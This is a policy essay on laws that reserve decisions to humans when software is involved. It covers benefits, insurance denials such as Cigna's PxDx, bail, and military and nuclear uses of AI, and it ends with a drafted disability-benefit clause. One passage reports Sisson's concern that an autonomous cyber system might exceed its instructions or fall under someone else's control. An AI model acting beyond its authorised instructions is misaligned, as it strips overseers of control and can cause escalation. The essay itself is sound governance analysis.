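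One way to reduce over-reliance on AI is to design the task better. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested interfaces that made people think before relying on the AI, for example by having them decide before they saw its advice. These interfaces reduced over-reliance more than explaining the advice did, but people liked them less. The method also takes longer, while the usual reason for buying the software is to save time.

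Training is another response, but the Pakistani doctors had been trained and still made more mistakes when given bad advice. Staff might learn more from practicing on errors their own software has made than from a general course on AI.

Green proposes that before an agency can use the software, it must show that the software suits the decision and that people can oversee it as planned, and the public must have a chance to review that evidence. This would have forced Michigan to test its fraud software and its staff's checks before accusing anyone.

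Green's survey shows what policies require, not how often they have led agencies to adopt bad software. Biber agrees that oversight alone can't legitimise a system but still considers oversight crucial. Green's remedy is also compatible with reserving decisions to humans, because a legislature can require a human to decide and require the agency to prove beforehand that this human will catch errors.

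### Four things to measure

| Sign | How to measure it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | The share of outputs that each reviewer changes, by type of case | Good software needs few overrides, and careless reviewers may override the wrong cases |
| Time per case | System logs of when the reviewer opened each file and when she decided | An average hides unread files; an open file may be unattended |
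| Planted errors | The share of deliberately wrong outputs she corrects, and of correct ones she changes | Staff may learn to recognise the test cases |
| Blame for overriding | The extra steps an override requires, and what happens to staff after a wrong override and after a wrong approval | Managers may not follow the written rules |

The last sign directly concerns authority. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that NaviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, expected staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length its algorithm predicted. UnitedHealth said the tool was a guide and did not make coverage decisions. But an employee who risks her job by departing from a prediction has little real authority to change it, even if she formally has that power.

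### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 on a system called PxDx at the American health insurer Cigna. The system checked each claim against a list of diagnoses Cigna accepted for that treatment. When the diagnosis wasn't on the list, a company doctor signed the denial. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

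The denials took 360,000 seconds in total, or 100 hours, so one doctor could have signed them all in two and a half working weeks. At two minutes per file, the work would have needed 10,000 hours, or about 29 doctors working full time for the two months.

Some claims may have been reviewed carefully, but 100 hours is enough for only 3,000 reviews of two minutes each, so at least 99% of the claims got less than two minutes. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that signing off 50 claims took about ten seconds. According to the same report, Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal.

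Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx matched codes, without using AI, to speed up payments for routine, low-cost procedures. It also said that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care.

A rule that a doctor must decide applies whether or not PxDx counts as AI. The point about timing is fair, although a patient could still be left with the bill. Cigna's best argument is that comparing two codes may not require medical judgment. If it doesn't, the law could openly let software make the comparison, because a doctor's signature suggests a judgment that nobody had time to make.

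### When the software is more accurate than its overseer

If software is nearly always right, a careful reviewer and one who never opens a file will both rarely override it, so the override rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is careful.

Suppose software makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and 2% of them are wrong. With *e* and *d* as in the lender example, and *f* for the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly changes, her review leaves this many wrong decisions:

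N·e·(1 − d) + N·(1 − e)·f

| Reviewer | Overrides | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 | 200 |
| Changes 2% of outputs at random | 200 | 392 |
| Corrects 80% of errors, spoils 0.5% of correct outputs | 209 | 89 |
| Corrects 80% of errors, spoils 5% of correct outputs | 650 | 530 |

The random reviewer and the best one both have an override rate of about 2%, but the random reviewer leaves more than four times as many wrong decisions. The reviewer with 650 overrides makes the results much worse than if she had signed everything, though she would look the most independent to a court.

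Review reduces errors only if *f* is below d·e/(1 − e). With these figures, the reviewer must spoil less than about 1.6% of the correct outputs. This limit falls as the software improves, so a check that used to reduce errors may add them after an update.

This doesn't settle whether to keep the human. A legislature may want a person to hear a driver before dismissing him, even if that doesn't make the decisions more accurate. Reviewers may also know things the software doesn't, and they can concentrate on the cases where they do.

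To measure *d* and *f*, an organisation can have a second person decide a random sample of cases without seeing the software's output and then investigate every disagreement. This finds the errors the software actually makes. But at an error rate of 2%, a sample of 500 cases contains only about ten errors. If the original reviewer caught eight of them, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%.

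Planted errors give a more precise figure with less work. If she catches 40 out of 50, the plausible range narrows to 67–89%. Airports use this method by projecting images of fake weapons into the X-rays of real luggage. The organisation must mix the planted cases with correct ones, or a reviewer who rejects everything will get a perfect score. It must also stop any planted refusal from reaching a real applicant. It should base the planted errors on mistakes the software has made before, and add new ones as the independent checks find them.

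## Choosing the criterion for a new list

Anyone writing a new list has to choose a criterion for which decisions to include. The existing texts use seven kinds of criterion, and the table orders the main texts by kind.

| Criterion | Text | Decision reserved | Form | Exceptions | Force | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on a person | GDPR Article 22 | Any with a legal or similarly significant effect | Prior human decision; review on appeal if an exception applies | Contract, authorisation by law, explicit consent | EU regulation | Data protection authorities, courts |
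| Effect, as a score | Canada's directive | Administrative decisions at Levels III and IV | Prior human decision | None, but mitigation points can lower the level | Government policy | Treasury Board |
| Named decision | Virginia's statute | Bail, sentencing, parole and others | Prior human decision | None | State statute | Courts |
| Named decision | California's SB 1120 | Denying, delaying or modifying care as medically unnecessary | Prior decision by a licensed professional | None | State statute | State regulators |
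| Named decision, plus equivalent effects | Platform Work Directive | Restricting, suspending or closing a worker's account | Prior human decision, then review | None | EU directive | Data protection authorities |
| Named office | Italy's Article 15 | Judges' and prosecutors' decisions on law, facts and orders | Prior human decision | None | National statute | Appeal courts |
| Discretion | Germany's Section 35a | Those that leave the official a choice or a margin of assessment | Prior human decision | Separate rules for tax and social benefits | National statute | Courts |
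| Class of system | EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Confirming a biometric match | Two people check before anyone acts | Policing, migration, border control and asylum, if the law finds two people disproportionate | EU regulation, from December 2027 | National authorities |
| Life and death, or irreversibility | UNESCO, paragraphs 26 and 36 | Those with such stakes or effects | Prior human decision, at least if irreversible | "As a rule", in paragraph 36 only | Soft law | Nobody |
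| Use of force | US Directive 3000.09 | Developing and fielding autonomous weapons | Prior approval by senior officials | Four exemptions; waiver for urgent military need | Departmental policy | The department |
| Use of force | Expert group's elements of 2026 | No individual attack | Control and human judgment | None, but each state sets its own limits | Soft law | Nobody |
| One named act | Biden–Xi sentence | Using nuclear weapons | Human control | None | Soft law | Nobody |
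| One named act and the steps around it | US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 | Actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions | Human in the loop | None | Government policy | The administration |

### Six cases

| Case | Result | Text |
|---|---|---|
| A German bank's software refuses a loan | Partly reserved | GDPR Article 22; if an exception applies, a person looks at the refusal only when the applicant asks |
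| A Californian health plan refuses to pay for an operation as medically unnecessary | Reserved | SB 1120 |
| A court in Virginia sets bail | Reserved | Virginia's statute, though a judge who copies the risk score may satisfy it |
| A US drone attacks a tank that it selected itself | Partly reserved | Directive 3000.09; officials approve the weapon, but nobody has to approve the strike |
| American software reports missiles that don't exist | Partly reserved | The 2022 review, for critical steps and for as long as the administration keeps that policy |
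| Military software shuts down another state's power grid | Not reserved | None of those in the first table |

None of the texts covers the attack on the power grid, and the reasons differ. Directive 3000.09 excludes cyber capabilities, and the Biden–Xi sentence concerns only nuclear weapons. UNESCO's criterion would fit, since patients on ventilators may die in a blackout, but the Recommendation applies only within UNESCO's mandate. Bessent's remark that no major military operation should start without human involvement might also cover the attack, but nobody has put it in writing.

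Location matters as much as subject. If the health plan were in Nebraska, its refusal would be only partly reserved to humans, because the law there says "sole basis". The strictest rules protect one identified person, such as a patient or a defendant, even though the blackout could harm thousands. This is partly because a legislature can bind its own insurers and courts but not a rival's armed forces, and few governments want to restrain only their own forces.

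### What each criterion costs

A criterion based on **effects** leaves its interpretation to judges, and until they rule, banks and applicants have to guess what it covers. The GDPR had applied for more than five years before the CJEU first interpreted Article 22, and German courts still disagree about what a claimant must prove. But such a criterion can cover decisions that legislators never thought of. The CJEU was able to apply Article 22 to SCHUFA, a credit agency, even though the article does not mention credit agencies.

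A list of **named decisions** can leave out serious ones. California's SB 947 covers a written warning but not a lost promotion, and only the legislature can add to the list. The best argument for naming decisions is that people can apply the rule without a lawyer. A dismissed packer can see that the law covers dismissal, and the engineer who builds the software can see which decisions need a person. Naming an office, as Italy does with judges, handles new decisions better because the rule covers whatever a judge decides. But if parliament moved traffic fines from the courts to an agency, the rule would no longer cover them.

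A statute can slow this ageing by letting a minister add decisions to the list but not remove them. Someone still has to choose what goes on it. Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, compares three ways for the United States and China to rank the military uses of AI that they might govern:

- by risk, meaning the probability of a crisis multiplied by its seriousness;
- by the number of foreseeable scenarios that could lead to one;
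- by how soon the technology will be ready for use.

She finds no reason to trust one method more than the others, and no accepted way to estimate the probabilities. Sun Chenghao, who comments on her paper from the Chinese side, thinks the third method is the easiest to apply but could miss an immature technology that suddenly advances. A welfare ministry can estimate probabilities better than either government because it can examine a random sample of its refusals and learn how often each kind is wrong, so ranking by risk makes sense there.

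The German test of **discretion** uses officials' time well because it sends them only the cases with something to weigh. But if the legislature changes "may" to "must" in a statute, the test no longer reserves those cases for officials.

Under the AI Act, a stadium that recognises banned fans by their faces will need two people to confirm each identification, but a stadium that recognises them by their phones or payment cards won't, even though the fan is refused entry either way. Rules for a **class of system** don't cover the same decision when another tool makes it, and they depend on a definition that people may dispute for years. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

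Some dangers do come from the tool itself. Face recognition can pick the wrong person out of thousands, so having a second person check the match is a sensible precaution. A regulator can also inspect a product before it has harmed anyone. Robin Geiss, the head of the UN's disarmament research institute, goes further. According to the Hong Kong newspaper SCMP, he suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define. Drafters would then not have to list decisions, but scientists would first have to agree on the thresholds.

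Irreversibility is the criterion that best matches the reason for requiring a human decision beforehand, but a drafter has to add a minimum level of harm. UNESCO's clause has no such minimum.

For the use of force, governments have mostly chosen flexible standards. The US standard of "appropriate levels" leaves the Pentagon to judge what its own rule requires. The expert group's phrase, "context-appropriate human judgment and control", had a similar problem, and delegations were still debating what it meant in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). Jiang writes in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that defining "meaningful human control" in practice will take more research on how armed forces use AI.

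The best argument for flexibility is the ship under missile attack, though a separate minimum for each kind of weapon would answer it too.

**One named act** is the easiest criterion for rivals to agree on, and a breach would be hard to explain away. But it doesn't cover anything that happens before the act. Geiss told SCMP that countries broadly agree on keeping AI strictly out of nuclear command and control, which would rule out its use for warnings and advice too. That seems to overstate the agreement, since no nuclear-armed state voted for the General Assembly's much milder resolution, and an interview in War on the Rocks describes continuing American work on AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems.

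### How the exceptions compare

| Exception | Who can use it | What protection remains | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent (GDPR) | The person affected | Human review if she asks | She may have no real alternative |
| Authorisation by law (GDPR) | A legislature | Safeguards in the law itself | Each new statute can widen it |
| Disproportionate burden (AI Act) | EU or national legislators | Ordinary human oversight | It can exempt some of the main users |
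| Urgent military need (US directive) | The Deputy Secretary of Defense, on request | The human judgment standard | No definition and no time limit |
| "As a rule" (UNESCO) | Anyone, since the text names nobody | Paragraph 26, which lacks the qualifier | No conditions at all |

Consent is the only exception here that the protected person controls, which is a reason to allow it when she has a real choice. A disabled man who needs money for rent will agree to almost anything on the form, so consent is a poor exception for decisions by a benefits agency.

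Authorisation by law at least requires a public debate. The military waiver doesn't, because one official in the department requests it from another. A drafter who needs an emergency exception would do better to copy the AI Act's 24-hour rule on live facial recognition, which involves an outside body. The same idea would improve the military waiver, which could, for example, lapse after 90 days unless someone outside the department renewed it.

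### Decisions about a whole population

Suppose a finance ministry lets software set next year's budget for home care, and the software cuts it by a tenth. Many disabled people lose help, but the ministry has made no decision about any one of them. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply, because it protects a person from decisions about "him or her". Canada's directive doesn't apply either, because it covers decisions about a client. For the same reason, neither covers decisions about laws or interest rates.

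Article 22 of the GDPR also doesn't require a person to make smaller general decisions. When a bank raises its cut-off score from 85 to 90, it will refuse thousands of later applicants. Article 22 may apply to each refusal, but a person doesn't have to choose the new score.

UNESCO's paragraph 26 comes closest to filling this gap because it covers irreversible effects, which need not fall on an identified person. The "non-delegable core" in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* would also include some of these decisions, but it is only a theory of government. The decision to go to war affects more people than any budget, and *Computer says, “war”?* (2026) treats AI's part in it as a mundane and immediate concern, not speculation about machines that escape human control. Of the texts in the first table, only the nuclear commitments come close to covering that decision.

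The omission is defensible because a rule that a human must decide would add little. Constitutions generally leave budgets and laws to elected officials, who answer to voters, and central banks usually have a committee of people who vote on interest rates. A rule could more usefully regulate how these decisions are prepared. If a model offers ministers three budgets, they choose among those three, so a law could require them to publish what they asked the model to optimise and which options it discarded.

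### Chains with no single decision

A claimant can lose her benefit through steps that each look routine, without any person or program clearly deciding to refuse it. One program gives her file a low priority, which delays her medical assessment. Another sends the appointment letter to an old address, and a third closes the claim because she didn't attend.

The "draws strongly" test from the SCHUFA judgment helps with short chains. In a chain of ten steps, though, each step may influence the next only slightly, and a claimant would struggle to show which one determined the outcome.

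Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, call it "as obvious as it is wrong" to rely on human approval before a machine uses lethal force. They argue that by the time the AI system prompts someone to approve or veto a strike, it is far too late in the process. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, likewise warns in *AI Decision Support Systems* that tools which only make recommendations can lead to misidentified targets, more harm to civilians or unintended escalation while a human remains formally in control.

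The Pentagon is building such a chain. NDTV reported that its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, announced a network of AI agents that would give commanders better information faster while "keeping human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". A commander at the end of that network may judge carefully without ever learning which buildings an agent left out.

Annett and Giordano are right that late approval can't correct an early mistake the approver can't see. But approval can still help, because an officer may know from another source that a building is a school. She needs both the authority to make the final decision and access to the steps that led to it. IAPS recommends clearer human accountability, research on reliability, standards for buying the tools, and training. These measures would make the process safer, but a drafter would still have to specify which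 steps a person must carry out.

The US Nuclear Posture Review covers, among other things, actions that *inform* the president's decision. SB 1120 instead requires the person who makes the final decision to check the patient's own records. This is easier to write into an ordinary statute because legislators don't have to list the steps that lead to the decision.

### The Brookings and Fudan proposals

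Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published the most concrete proposals for the power grid case in September 2026, before that month's meeting between Trump and Xi. Sisson and Jiang belong to a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

Sisson's rule that only humans may start AI-enabled cyberattacks covers attacks on the other country's nuclear command systems and strategically important infrastructure, The Straits Times reports. That surely includes a power grid. Jiang would add protections for critical infrastructure, including energy, finance and healthcare. The criterion is therefore the target, which has a clear advantage over the effect on a person. The rule applies without anyone having to identify the people harmed, who could number in the millions in a blackout.

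Sisson's reason for it is the risk of misunderstanding. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might be unable to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered. Jiang worries about defensive systems as well. One side's AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other side might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate, so he also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents.

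The word "start" in Sisson's proposal is hard to apply. Suppose a general authorises software in January to defend military networks by any effective means, and in March it disables a foreign grid. The general could claim to have started the operation, so a treaty based on the proposal should require a person to approve the particular target shortly before the attack. The treaty would also have to specify which countries it protects, since "the other country" covers only China and the United States.

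In the earlier Brookings paper, Colin Kahl, from the American side of the dialogue, suggested two related pledges. The first would bar each country from using AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command systems, whoever gave the order. This is stricter than Sisson's rule, which still lets a human start such an attack. The second would require a person to authorise any use of weapons when the two armed forces meet in peacetime, for example when a fighter intercepts a patrol aircraft. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require such a prior human decision for each use of force.

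Kahl also explains why such pledges are hard to check. The same software may run on civilian and military networks, and a drone that uses AI looks much like one that doesn't. Politics is a further obstacle. Trump has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage, and Beijing sees many American technology controls as attempts to preserve US dominance.

### A clause for refusals of disability benefit

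A legislature that wants to protect disability claimants should name the decision. There are only a few kinds of refusal, a mistake can cost someone her home, and claimants need a rule they can understand without waiting for a court. A first draft might read:

> An official must decide every refusal of disability benefit before it takes effect.

A man with epilepsy is in hospital when the agency sends him a form. He doesn't return it within 30 days, so the software treats his claim as withdrawn. The agency can argue that it refused nothing. The draft identifies decisions by name, and a common weakness of this approach is that an agency can reach the same result under another name. Defining the decision by its outcome, in this case that the man gets no money, would fix this.

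Software reads a woman's medical reports and gives her seven points for her difficulties with walking, washing and cooking. The law requires eight. An official sees only the total, confirms that it is too low and signs the refusal. The official has decided, as the draft requires, but with that total she could only refuse. The software had already made the real decision, which was how far the woman can walk.

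An amended clause deals with both cases:

> 1. This section applies when the agency closes a claim for disability benefit without an award, awards less than the person claimed, or reduces, suspends or stops the benefit.
> 2. None of these actions takes effect until an official has decided on it.
> 3. Before deciding, the official must read the person's evidence and assess for herself every disputed point that could change the outcome. No score or recommendation binds her. She must record her reasons.
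> 4. The only exception is when the civil register confirms that the person has died.
> 5. If the agency breaches this section, the claim stays open or the existing benefit continues until an official has decided. The person may ask the tribunal to order this.

The first line now covers the missing form. The third line would make the official read what the woman's doctor wrote about her walking. The wider first line needs an exception for death, because otherwise an official would have to stop each dead person's payments. The fifth line gives the agency a reason to comply, since an unlawful refusal saves it no money while it keeps paying an existing benefit.

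The clause doesn't cover the choice of eight points as the threshold, which affects every claimant at once. Parliament could make that choice itself by writing the number into the statute. It should also pay for enough officials to read the refused claims. If the agency refuses 40,000 claims a year and each takes half an hour to read, the officials need 20,000 hours a year. If they get only three minutes per claim, they will soon go back to checking totals.
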